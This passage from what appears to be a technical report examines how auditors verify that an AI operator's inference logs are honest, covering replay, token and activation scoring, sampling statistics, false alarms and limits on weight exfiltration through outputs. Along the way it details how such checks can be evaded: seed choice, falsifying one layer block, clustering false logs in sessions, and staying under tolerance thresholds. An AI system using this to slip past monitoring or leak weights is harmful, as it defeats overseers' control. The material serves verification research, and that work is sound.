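A re-run months later needs the weights and software that were in use when the log was made. One of Cankaya's sample rules for a treaty between rival states would require developers to give an independent body a hash of every saved version of a model. An auditor could then check that the operator has supplied the right weights.

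Old weights take little space to store compared with the logs. If the operator of the example model released a new version every month and kept each for two years, it would store 240 TB of weights, which would fit on about ten large hard drives. Software builds are much smaller. Working chips are harder to keep, but they are needed because an old build may not run on a new chip, and a new chip may round differently. The auditor needs at least one working machine for each chip design in the logs, or a substitute that passes the same tests the H200 passed as a substitute for the H100.

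Large operators run several types of chip, tune their settings to the traffic and install updates often. If exact replay required every server to match one reference system, they would have to delay each improvement until all their servers and the auditor could switch together.

Cankaya's experiments used standard software at full speed, and his method only requires the operator to record which version ran. Different servers can use different versions, and the operator can update any of them as long as it keeps the old builds, so that the auditor can load the one recorded in the log.

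All this variety makes replays less efficient for the auditor. Suppose the operator installs a new build every week on four combinations of chip and layout. That makes 208 set-ups a year, so a yearly sample of 3,200 logs would contain only about 15 from each. The rack needs 36 logs with the same set-up to replay them efficiently, so it would run less than half full, and differences in batch size would divide the logs further. The operator could reduce the problem by updating less often or by using batch-invariant kernels. Otherwise the auditor has to draw more logs from fewer set-ups or use more compute for each replay.

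## How is a log judged when the re-run differs slightly?

An auditor that accepts small numerical differences can check logs in one pass on its own hardware, but it needs a rule for deciding which differences are small enough to be rounding error. The best-tested rules measure how far each logged token is from the one the auditor expected, then average these distances over many tokens.

### Scoring one token by hand

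The model gives each candidate for the next token a score, called a logit. vLLM and most other serving software then add random noise to each logit and pick the candidate with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with the probability the model assigns it. An auditor who knows the seed used to generate the noise can reproduce it. Only the logits can then differ between the original run and the re-run, and if the log is honest, they differ only by rounding.

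Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the auditor's re-run gives these numbers:

| Candidate | Auditor's logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14.20 | 0.31 | 14.51 |
| Tuesday | 13.90 | 0.63 | 14.53 |
| Friday | 12.50 | 0.40 | 12.90 |

The auditor expects "Tuesday", but the log has "Monday", and their totals differ by only 0.02. If the operator's chips rounded Monday's logit to 14.23 instead of 14.20, Monday's total would have been 14.54, the highest. If the log had "Friday", the gap would be 1.63, which is far too large for ordinary rounding to explain.

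This gap is the score in Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose:

total = logit + temperature × noise

score = highest total − total of the logged token

The temperature, which controls how random the choice is, is 1 in this example. A token that matches the auditor's expectation scores zero. Operators often discard unlikely candidates before the draw, and if the auditor's run discarded the logged token, that token's score is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues cap the scores so that a few such tokens can't dominate the average.

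One token rarely settles anything, so the full check has four steps:

1. The auditor generates text on set-ups that it considers honest, such as several types of GPU, and scores it.
2. It sets a threshold that only a small share of these honest batches of tokens exceed.
3. It runs the operator's log through the model in one pass, regenerates the noise, and scores every output token.
4. It averages the scores over a batch of tokens and flags the batch if the average is above the threshold.

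### Which changes the score detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. They collected about a million output tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups had legitimate differences in the GPUs, the software or how the model was divided. Others had a deliberate fault, such as 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones.

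The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. A value of 1 means the check separated faulty batches from honest ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. The values cover only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
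| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The check needs many tokens because most tokens are easy to predict, and a slightly wrong model usually picks the same ones. With 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched, and even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% did. The example log's 100,000 output tokens are more than enough to judge the operator's set-up as a whole, but a typical answer of 444 tokens is too short to show on its own whether it was generated with an 8-bit cache.

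The check missed the temperature change because the auditor was allowing for differences between GPUs. When both sides used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The method of averaging the scores also affects what the check detects. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the software pick at random between the top two candidate tokens 1% of the time. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the plain average missed the bug, but an average of only the largest scores caught it with 10,000 tokens.

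Without the seed, an auditor can still measure how probable the logged text is under the model, but this test is easier to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model to 0.89, which made its text as probable on average as the real model's. The seedless test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the 4-bit weights.

Token-DiFR needs only the tokens, seed and settings that a usable log already contains. At temperature zero it doesn't need the seed, because the software always picks the top candidate. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's scores were consistent with the near-16-bit model it advertised, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised 8-bit one. The other three differed more from the reference. Two of them used an older version of the standard text that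 surrounds a user's message, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows a difference from the declared set-up, but the auditor still has to find the cause.

### Comparing internal values

Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. There are thousands of these values per token, so the operator and the auditor use the same random projection to shrink them to a short fingerprint. The operator sends its fingerprints with the output, and the auditor measures how far they are from its own.

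This detected 4-bit weights on the 30-billion-parameter model with 2 to 4 tokens, and the 8-bit cache with about 16. For almost perfect detection of the 8-bit cache, the operator had to send an average of 0.375 bytes per token when both sides used H200 GPUs, and 30 bytes when the operator used A100s and the auditor H200s. For the example log's output, those rates come to about 38 KB and 3 MB. TOPLOC, the earlier fingerprinting method, needed 0.75 and 54 bytes per token in the same two setups.

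A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text. An operator could write any text, run the declared model over it, and send matching fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

### How much could an output carry that the model doesn't explain?

Even a small allowance for rounding might let an operator, or an intruder on its servers, hide data in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies the theft of a model's weights through its answers. It calculates an upper limit on how much data could leave this way, whatever method the intruder uses.

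Their measure counts how many tokens the auditor would accept at each position. If the auditor would accept only one, the choice of token carries no hidden information. If it would accept two, the choice can carry at most one bit, and if four, at most two bits:

hidden information ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Without a check, any token in the vocabulary could appear, so each token could carry about 16 bits and the example log's 100,000 output tokens could carry 200 KB. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, rounding left more than one token acceptable at only about 2% of positions. If two tokens were acceptable at each of these positions, the log could carry 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes.

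The measured limit was looser because the scores are imperfect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible score. Rejecting every token with that score would cause false alarms, and accepting them all would be too lenient. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a middle category for tokens that fail the seed test but are still among the model's top few candidates, typically its top eight. They call these tokens suspicious and count each as three bits, since log₂ 8 is 3.

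Rinberg and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the original capacity for leaking data remained, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. At most about 1 KB could leak through the example log. They expect real leaks to be much smaller, because the calculation assumes an intruder who makes perfect use of every open choice.

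The paper reports the false-alarm rate for this result inconsistently, as below 1% per token in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. An honest log of 100,000 tokens would have up to 1,000 wrongly flagged tokens at the first rate and 10 at the second.

The result may also be weaker in large services. The limit loosened slightly as prompts grew from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, and the example log is about 80 times longer than that. Rinberg and colleagues also sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. Its answers branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine. The models differ, but a busy service probably has more numerical noise than a laboratory test, so its auditor would have to accept more tokens.

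The limit also depends on who controls the randomness. If the operator can choose the seed, an output can carry hidden information even when it matches its seed perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues want a trusted generator to produce the seed and tie it to the request, with a cap on retries. Some forms of speculative decoding also leave more room for hidden information, because they accept a drafted token that is likely enough even if the main model would have picked another.

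### Making this limit the goal of verification

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the 2026 proposal for a looser test, would make this kind of limit the basis for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other's hardware. Like the MIRI plan, it relies on commitments to the operator's traffic and on random challenges. It includes a plan for a prototype but no working system.

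The audit only aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre, so the auditor can accept a re-run on another chip and count the remaining differences as space that could hold hidden information.

How useful this is depends on what the operator wants to get out of the data centre. A service with OpenRouter's volume generates about 200 billion output tokens a day, which could carry 400 GB at 16 bits per token. If 0.5% of that capacity remained, the limit would be 2 GB a day. Moving the example model's 10 TB of weights out would then take almost 14 years instead of 25 days. But 2 GB of text is hundreds of millions of words, so the limit would hardly restrict an undeclared job that produced written reports. It also wouldn't restrict a job whose results stayed inside the data centre.

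### Loose and tight thresholds

Exact matching leaves no such room, but it rejects honest logs when the auditor's chip is a different type from the one that produced them. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for deterministic AI services, reports no exact matches between an A100 and an H100. A tolerance solves this, but it must be wide enough to allow every difference the auditor considers honest.

Those differences can be larger than the ones caused by cheating. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model had an average score of 0.06 when run honestly on Hugging Face's Transformers software and 0.05 when run on vLLM with 4-bit weights. A threshold that accepted the honest run would have trouble catching the 4-bit one. They left the Transformers runs out of their main comparison for this model. They suggest that an auditor could instead choose a known change, such as an 8-bit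 cache, and flag anything that differs more than that. This is simple to calibrate, but the auditor would then accept an undeclared 8-bit cache.

Cankaya found that the number format usually causes the largest differences, followed roughly by the attention software and then the type of chip. Batch size has one of the smallest effects, so a tolerance wide enough for a different chip hid a false batch size in his tests. He thinks statistical checks can limit what an operator hides this way but never rule it out.

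Even the narrowest tolerance can miss real faults. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, added errors to the arithmetic of a small model that used 8-bit integers. Five of the errors affected the step that rescales the result of a matrix multiplication and rounds it to 16 bits. The checks missed four of these five in every test. Each missed error changed a result by at most one rounding step. Correct kernels can also differ by one step, so no tolerance could distinguish these errors from correct results.

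Chen avoids the problem by restricting the scaling factors to powers of two. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so it adds no rounding error and the order of the multiplications doesn't affect the result. With this change, two kernels that had matched exactly in 8 of 196 layers matched in all 196. Prediction quality changed by less than 0.5% at each of three model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. The operator would have to convert its weights to this format before serving the model.

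Errors of one rounding step hardly matter to a customer checking whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model. They matter more when rival states audit each other, because rounding differences may be the only sign of undeclared work in the output.

An auditor can also set separate limits for different kinds of mismatch. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving which model produced an answer, has one public threshold for the share of computation outside the rounding tolerance and another for the share of tokens that break the sampling rule. The auditor can then allow for noisy arithmetic without also letting more tokens break the sampling rule.

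### False alarms in a day of 3,000 checks

Karvonen and colleagues report most of their results at a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch of tokens. An auditor that treats each log as one batch and checks 3,000 honest logs a day should expect 30 false alarms a day (3,000 × 0.01).

| False-alarm rate per log | False alarms per day | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | about 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 | about 1,100 |
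| 0.01% | 0.3 | about 110 |
| 0.0001% | 0.003 | about 1 |

Thirty false alarms a day might be tolerable for a company checking its own servers for bugs. Between rival states, even three accusations a day against an honest operator would soon discredit the system. But very low false-alarm rates are hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million honest logs with no alarms. Checking that many example logs would take one rack more than three years.

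A long log will almost always contain some flagged tokens, so the auditor also needs a rule for how many to allow. At a false-flag rate of 0.01% per token, an honest example log would have 10 on average. If the auditor rejected only logs with 25 or more, and false flags were independent, an honest log would be rejected about once in 21,000 checks, or roughly once a week. An operator could then add a dozen bad tokens to a typical log and still pass. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because some prompts produce many more near ties than others. Rinberg and colleagues leave this rule open because the right one depends on whether an intruder spreads the data over many users or concentrates it in a few answers.

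The auditor can reduce false alarms by using the one-pass check as a filter and replaying only the flagged logs token by token. At the prices used earlier, 3,000 one-pass checks of the example log cost about $10,200. Replaying 30 flagged logs one at a time, at $58 to $180 each, adds $1,700 to $5,400. Exact replay of all 3,000 would cost at least $36,000, even in full batches.

Replaying only flagged logs misses cheating that stays below the threshold, so the auditor should also replay a few randomly chosen unflagged logs. If a flagged log can't be replayed exactly, the auditor has to either dismiss the alarm or accuse an operator that may have done nothing wrong.

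## How many logs must be re-run, and what share of a fleet does that take?

An auditor who re-runs 3,000 randomly chosen logs and finds none false can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one log in a thousand is false. The sample size needed hardly depends on how many logs the operator has. For the example log, 3,000 checks a day would take between 0.13% and 0.44% of a 200,000-GPU fleet, even if three separate clusters repeat every check.

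### The chance of finding a false log

Suppose that a share p of the operator's logs is false, and that re-running a false log always exposes it. One random draw misses the false logs with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one false log = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one log in a thousand is false, an auditor who re-runs 3,000 logs chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false log, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

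If 0.1% or more of the logs were false, all 3,000 checks would come back clean less than 5% of the time, so a clean result is evidence that the false share is below 0.1%. The probability that the operator is honest also depends on how much the auditor trusted the operator beforehand, so a clean result does not mean that this probability is 95%.

For small shares, the auditor can find n, the number of logs to re-run, by dividing 3 by the share of false logs it wants to rule out. This gives 95% confidence, and dividing 4.6 by the share gives 99%. Cankaya calculates that 300 clean checks rule out a false share above about 1%, and that 10,000 rule out one above 0.03%.

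The formula doesn't contain the total number of logs, because each draw has the same chance of hitting a false log whether the operator has a million logs or a billion. It is slightly approximate, since an auditor wouldn't draw the same log twice. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) gives the exact version for spot checks of stored files. For N logs, of which m are false:

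chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n logs from N. The table applies the formula to 3,000 checks when 0.1% of the logs are false.

| Logs in total | False logs | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 95.0% |
| 17 billion | 17 million | 95.0% |

The last row uses Cankaya's estimate of the daily requests on 200,000 GPUs serving a 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor would check one in 5.7 million of those requests. The small service is a little easier to audit because 3,000 checks cover nearly a third of its logs.

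### From checks to racks

At 34 seconds each, 3,000 one-pass checks of the example log take 28 hours of rack time, so 1.2 racks running around the clock can finish them in a day. Exact replay in full batches takes 117 seconds per log, so replaying 3,000 logs in a day requires 4.1 racks.

In an audit between rival states, each check would run on three clusters that different parties trust. That brings the total to 3.5 racks (255 GPUs) for one-pass checks and 12.2 racks (878 GPUs) for exact replay. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs has about 2,800 such racks, so the audit would take 0.13% of the fleet with one-pass checks or 0.44% with exact replay.

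Both figures are below the 1% of hardware cost that Cankaya considers ideal. But exact replay would take 1.4% of the fleet if the software used only a quarter of the full memory bandwidth, and 2.2% if it replayed each log alone at 181 tokens per second.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The smaller model has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. It has half the example model's layers and half its attention width. The shorter log has the same mix of input and output as the example log. All shares are for three clusters.

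| Case | Checks per day | Rack time per check, one pass / exact replay | Share of fleet, one pass | Share of fleet, exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example log, 0.1% false, 95% confidence | 3,000 | 34 s / 117 s | 0.13% | 0.44% |
| 99% confidence | 4,600 | 34 s / 117 s | 0.20% | 0.67% |
| Rule out 1% false | 300 | 34 s / 117 s | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rule out 0.01% false | 30,000 | 34 s / 117 s | 1.3% | 4.4% |
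| Logs of 100,000 tokens | 3,000 | 1.0 s / 1.7 s | 0.004% | 0.007% |
| Model a tenth the size | 3,000 | 7.5 s / 28 s | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| Attention compressed as in DeepSeek-V4 | 3,000 | 8 s / 11 s | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The number of checks depends far more on the share of false logs to be ruled out than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more checks, while ruling out a share ten times smaller takes ten times as many. Cutting the logs to a tenth of their length reduces the hardware needed by more than a factor of ten.

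An auditor would buy more hardware than the smallest shares in the table suggest, because each cluster needs about half a rack just to hold the example model. Three clusters would therefore take 0.05% of the fleet. With short logs, that hardware would sit idle most of the day.

The example log is also much longer than a typical request. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that in the DeepSeek-V4 runs of the coding-session benchmark mentioned earlier, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 1% had more than 675,000. On the example model, a one-pass check would take 0.8 seconds for the median request and 17 seconds for one at the 99th percentile. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives an average of roughly 2 seconds. An auditor sampling that traffic would need less than two rack-hours a day per cluster.

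The number of checks is the same for any fleet size, so an audit takes a larger share of a small operator's fleet. The same daily audit of example logs takes 1.3% to 4.4% of a fleet of 20,000 GPUs and 13% to 44% of a fleet of 2,000. A small operator could spread the 3,000 checks over a month, but the auditor could then make the same statement only about the whole month's logs, not about those of any single day. Several small operators could also share one set of audit clusters, though each would still need its own sample.

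### What it would take to re-run everything

Recomputing every log would remove the element of chance. An auditor that does this token by token repeats the operator's work, so it needs about as much hardware as the operator for each cluster.

One-pass checks usually take less compute. In vLLM (2026)'s tests of DeepSeek-R1 on a GB300 system, each GPU generated 3,072 output tokens per second when requests had 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. In the earlier prefill-only test, each GPU processed 22,476 tokens per second. Serving one request therefore took about 0.33 GPU-seconds, while running all 3,000 tokens through prefill would take about 0.13 GPU-seconds. At those speeds, an auditor could check every request with 41% of the operator's hardware.

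The result depends heavily on the software. Prefill was much slower for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the same tests, so the auditor would need 115% of the operator's hardware to check its answers.

These tests used fresh text for every request, so they leave out the cache reuse an auditor loses by re-running requests separately. In *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed two hours of traffic from large clusters that serve coding agents for Alibaba's cloud service. More than 80% of the input was reusable, compared with 54% to 62% in earlier studies of chat.

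Re-running requests without the cache can take far more compute than serving them did. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one company's coding work with Claude Code used 15.31 billion input tokens, 99.3% of which came from the cache, and produced 20.2 million output tokens. The service had to compute only the uncached input and the output, about 127 million tokens. Re-running every request from an empty cache would mean computing 120 times as many.

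That doesn't mean 120 times the hardware, because decode takes more time per token than prefill and the operator also spends time reading its caches. Measured speeds give a better estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* lists 71,955 tokens per second per GPU on agent traffic, including cached tokens, when each user receives 50 tokens per second. PyTorch reports about 11,200 for the same model on a GB300 system at a similar speed per user. The PyTorch test used 8,192 input and 1,024 output tokens, and SemiAnalysis' *Prefix caching* says such tests turn off cache reuse.

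At the slower rate, recomputing all the agent traffic would take 6.4 times as many GPUs as serving it. Running only prefill would reduce this to 3.5 times if V4-Pro ran at 40% of the chip's peak, or about 20,000 tokens per second. The real figure could be higher because the agents' contexts were much longer than 8,192 tokens.

An auditor who has all the logs can avoid most of this by checking whole sessions, as described earlier. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found 54 to 560 input tokens per output token in agent workloads, but only 1.5 to 7.3 when counting just the new input in each request.

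Subtracting the prefill time from vLLM's mixed test of R1 gives a decode speed of about 4,200 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, a complete one-pass audit would take an estimated 37% of the operator's hardware with 1.5 new input tokens per output token, and 66% with 7.3. Checking the example log takes 34 seconds, which is 29% of the 117 seconds the operator's most efficient generation takes. An operator that serves its customers faster uses more hardware per token, so the auditor's share would be smaller.

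| What one cluster re-runs | Share of the operator's fleet |
|---|---|
| 3,000 example logs a day, in one pass | 0.04% |
| 3,000 example logs a day, token by token | 0.15% |
| Every session, in one pass | 29–66% |
| Every session, token by token | about 100% |
| Every request separately, in one pass, with no cache | 350–640% |

With three clusters, even the least compute-intensive form of complete recomputation would take most of a second fleet. A company checking its own service could use spare capacity. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied two weeks of requests to an agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs and found that requests on weekday nights arrived at 17.6% of the daytime rate. Rival states couldn't use the operator's spare capacity for an audit, because the auditor doesn't trust the operator's chips.

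### How the auditor must draw the sample

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which logs the auditor will pick. If it could, it would make sure those logs were accurate, and no number of checks would expose false records among the others. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning jobs, requires the provider to seal its records before anyone draws the random numbers that select the steps to replay.

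Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market where strangers sell inference on their own GPUs. Each finished job has a signed receipt. After the deadline for filing receipts, a public source releases a random number, and a hash of the receipt and that number determines whether an auditor re-runs the job. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the market's operator can't secretly protect some workers or single out others.

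*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach for commercial AI services, in which the auditor sends questions while posing as a customer and asks for proof only after the answers arrive. This doesn't require a list of everybody's requests, but it works only if the provider can't tell the auditor from its customers. It can't sample a company's internal jobs, since no customer sends those.

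The auditor also needs a complete list of jobs to sample from. If the operator leaves 1% of its jobs off the list, 3,000 clean checks provide no evidence about the missing jobs. Lin and Zhang treat a missing receipt as a dispute, so a worker can't escape an audit by failing to file a receipt. In the MIRI plan, the list comes from the network taps.

The chance of catching false logs also depends on whether each item on that list is a request or a session. The trace that Zheng and colleagues studied covered 11.69 million requests in 948,400 sessions. The median session had two requests, but the busiest 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of all requests. If 0.1% of the requests were false and the operator packed them into sessions of 250 requests each, they would fill about 47 sessions. An auditor who drew 3,000 sessions uniformly at random would have a 14% chance of drawing at least one of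 those 47. Drawing 3,000 requests the same way would give a 95% chance of including at least one false request.

The auditor can therefore sample requests and check the whole session each one belongs to. If it cares more about hidden computation than about the number of false answers, it can sample in proportion to tokens or computing time. Longer logs then come up more often, so the average check takes longer. For the *AgentX* traffic, the average would rise from roughly 2 seconds to 5.

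Finally, the draws have to be independent. The example log contains about 225 answers, so 14 such logs contain more than 3,000. But checking those 14 logs is not equivalent to 3,000 separate draws, because an operator that cheats for one customer may falsify that customer's entire session. If one session in a thousand were false, checking 14 would have only a 1.4% chance of finding a false one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, likewise counts requests that share one proof as a single draw.

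### When a re-run can miss a false log

The formula assumes that re-running a false log always exposes it. Exact replay comes close to this, but a tolerance check may not. If a check catches a false log with probability d, the auditor has to replace p with p × d.

Guo and colleagues measured d, the share of false answers that a check catches, for single answers to short questions. When a provider served an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one, their test caught between 42% and 99% of the answers. When the provider used 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, the test caught as few as 1.3%. They argue that even a low catch rate is enough, because a provider has to cheat often to save money. If it cheats on 10% of requests (p) and each check catches 1% of the false answers, p × d is again 0.1%, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer.

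Such a weak test is much less useful to an auditor looking for rarer cheating. With d at 1.3%, 3,000 clean checks rule out only false shares above 7.7%. Ruling out shares above 0.1% would take about 230,000 clean checks. Long logs help because the check can average over more tokens, but only if much of the log is false. One false answer among the 225 in the example log could still go undetected in the average.

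False alarms also increase the number of checks needed. To rule out a false share of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 4,700 checks if it accepts one unexplained mismatch and about 7,750 if it accepts up to three. With 7,750 checks, the one-pass audit of the example log takes 0.33% of the fleet instead of 0.13%.

Guo and colleagues allow three failures in 3,000 daily checks. By their estimate, this threshold would reject an honest provider less than once in ten million days. Each day's audit would have only about a 35% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, but the chance of that provider escaping every audit for a month would be about two in a million.

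More checks can't make up for a test that raises too many false alarms. In Lin and Zhang's market, a worker caught cheating loses the payments for its last seven days of work. Honest workers lose theirs too if the test wrongly flags them, and extra checks raise the risk of being flagged in the same proportion for cheats and honest workers. If honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income this way, and the test catches 90% of cheating, no number of checks can both deter cheats and keep honest workers unless the false-alarm rate is below 0.9%.

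If the test is good enough, very few checks can deter cheating. Lin and Zhang calculate that 0.32 re-runs per worker per day make cheating unprofitable, no matter how many jobs the worker does. A busy worker has more unpaid earnings to lose, so the auditor can check a smaller share of its jobs. Checking at this rate doesn't measure how much cheating occurs, and it deters only workers who care about the money, whereas a state that breaks a treaty may value the result more than any penalty.

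### Rare events

For a model 100 times larger than the one in his first estimate, Cankaya expects the same 200,000 GPUs to handle about 170 million requests a day. If 3,000 checks find no false logs, up to about 0.1% of logs could still be false at 95% confidence, or 170,000 a day.

An operator that keeps cheating is more likely to be caught. If 0.01% of its requests are false, 3,000 checks a day have a 26% chance of exposing it on any one day and a 95% chance over ten days. If only one request is false, the auditor has to find it in that day's checks or go back to old logs later. With 170 million requests that day, the chance of checking the false one that day is about one in 57,000.

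If the number of false logs stays fixed as the fleet grows, the auditor has to re-run the same share of all logs to find them, so the sample grows with the fleet. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on tampering with compressed model files, shows that spot checks approach a complete re-run as the number of altered parts falls to one.

| False logs among all logs | Share to re-run for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
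|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Suppose a replay server has 1% of the computing power of the operator's fleet, and re-running a log takes ten times as much computation as producing it did, perhaps because the server has to emulate another type of chip. The server can then re-run one log in a thousand. On average, the operator could run about 1,000 false computations before the server caught one. The chance of detection is 63% by the thousandth false computation and 95% by the three-thousandth.

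One-pass checks would cover a much larger share of the logs. If the fleet produced only example logs, at 117 seconds of rack time each, one cluster with 1% of the fleet could check 3.4% of them. An operator would then expect to be caught after about 30 false logs.

Whether 30 or 1,000 false logs are tolerable depends on what somebody could do with them. One example log's output can carry at most 200 KB, so smuggling out the example model's 10 TB of weights would take at least 50 million logs. Either server would almost certainly detect the theft long before it was complete. But instructions for making a weapon can fit in one log, and a sampled audit will almost certainly miss a single false log.

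The auditor can improve its odds by concentrating on the logs that matter most. In the MIRI plan, the operator may label its records by type so the auditor can choose which types to challenge. If a sensitive category made up 1% of traffic, 3,000 draws from that category alone would support a limit of 0.1% on its false share, or 0.001% of all traffic. A random sample of all traffic would need about 300,000 checks to support the same 0.001% limit. Because the operator writes the labels, the auditor still has to sample the other categories for mislabelled records. Even within a sensitive category of 1.7 million requests a day, 3,000 draws would have only about a 1 in 570 chance of including a particular request.

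## Can an auditor check inference for less than a full re-run?

Several methods reduce the auditor's work, some almost to nothing, but the stronger ones require the operator to compute more. The most demanding is a cryptographic proof, which takes roughly 40 to 90 times as much computing as running the model. Even that is practical for logs of ordinary length, because an audit needs only a few thousand checks a day.

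### Fingerprints shorten the record, not the computation

A model's last layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the *hidden state*, from which the model computes the scores for the next token. An auditor could compare these numbers with the ones it recomputes, but storing them for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B takes 262 KB. TOPLOC, one of the one-pass schemes mentioned earlier, needs 258 bytes for the same 32 tokens.

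Ong and colleagues save this space by keeping only the largest values, because rounding disturbs small values the most. When two nearly equal numbers cancel out, for example, the order of addition may determine whether the result is exactly zero. The record must also include each value's position in the list, and storing the positions directly would take more space than the values. TOPLOC treats each position and value as a point and stores the coefficients of the polynomial that passes through all the points. At two bytes per number, 128 coefficients and one number for decoding the positions take 258 bytes.

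To check this polynomial, the auditor needs its own hidden states for comparison, so it has to run the tokens through every layer of the model. It then finds the largest values in those states, looks up the operator's values at the same positions, and accepts the record if the differences stay within set limits. For the example log's output, the encoding would take up 0.8 MB instead of 3.3 GB, but the check would still take 34 seconds. Ong and colleagues say that validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation, but that speedup is the usual advantage of prefill over decode.

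In tests on three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Like other activation fingerprints, it can't show that the model generated the text.

### Replaying a few layers

To compute less, the auditor needs a trustworthy starting point partway through the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who fine-tune or run models on a cloud provider's machines. The provider divides the layers into blocks, stores the values that pass from each block to the next, and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer later picks a block to check.

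The check runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what is inside. It loads the block's weights and stored input, checks them against the hashes, recomputes the block's output, and compares that with the stored output, allowing for rounding. Each block's output is the next one's input, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct. Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE with several open models on protected hardware and report modest overhead. They don't consider attacks on that hardware.

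If the example model's 120 layers formed 30 blocks of four, replaying one block of the example log would require about 1.1 seconds of rack time and 333 GB of weights, compared with 34 seconds and 10 TB for all 30 blocks. But storing the values at the block boundaries would require about 1 TB per log, compared with 3 to 4 MB for the tokens. A rack that generated 740 example logs a day, the most its memory bandwidth allows, would add more than 700 TB of boundary values daily. If the rack's software were exactly repeatable, the operator could store only hashes of these values and recompute the values when challenged, but recomputing them would require a full re-run.

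How much rack time the auditor saves depends on how the operator cheats. If the operator used less precise weights throughout, every block would be false, so the auditor could check just one block in each of 3,000 logs. That would take about an hour of rack time instead of 28 hours.

However, an operator trying to pass off a false answer can compute 29 blocks correctly and falsify the last. A random block check would catch this only one time in 30, so the auditor would need 90,000 block checks, which take as much computing as 3,000 full re-runs. Checking a few blocks works well against a provider that skips computation to save money, but it saves no computing compared with full re-runs when the operator is willing to compute nearly the whole run.

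### Following one path through the model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks far less than a block. The operator commits to every intermediate value with a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that lets the operator later reveal one value and prove that it was in the original set. The auditor picks one number in the model's output at random, asks for the numbers that fed into it, and recomputes that sum with the correct weights. The auditor then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

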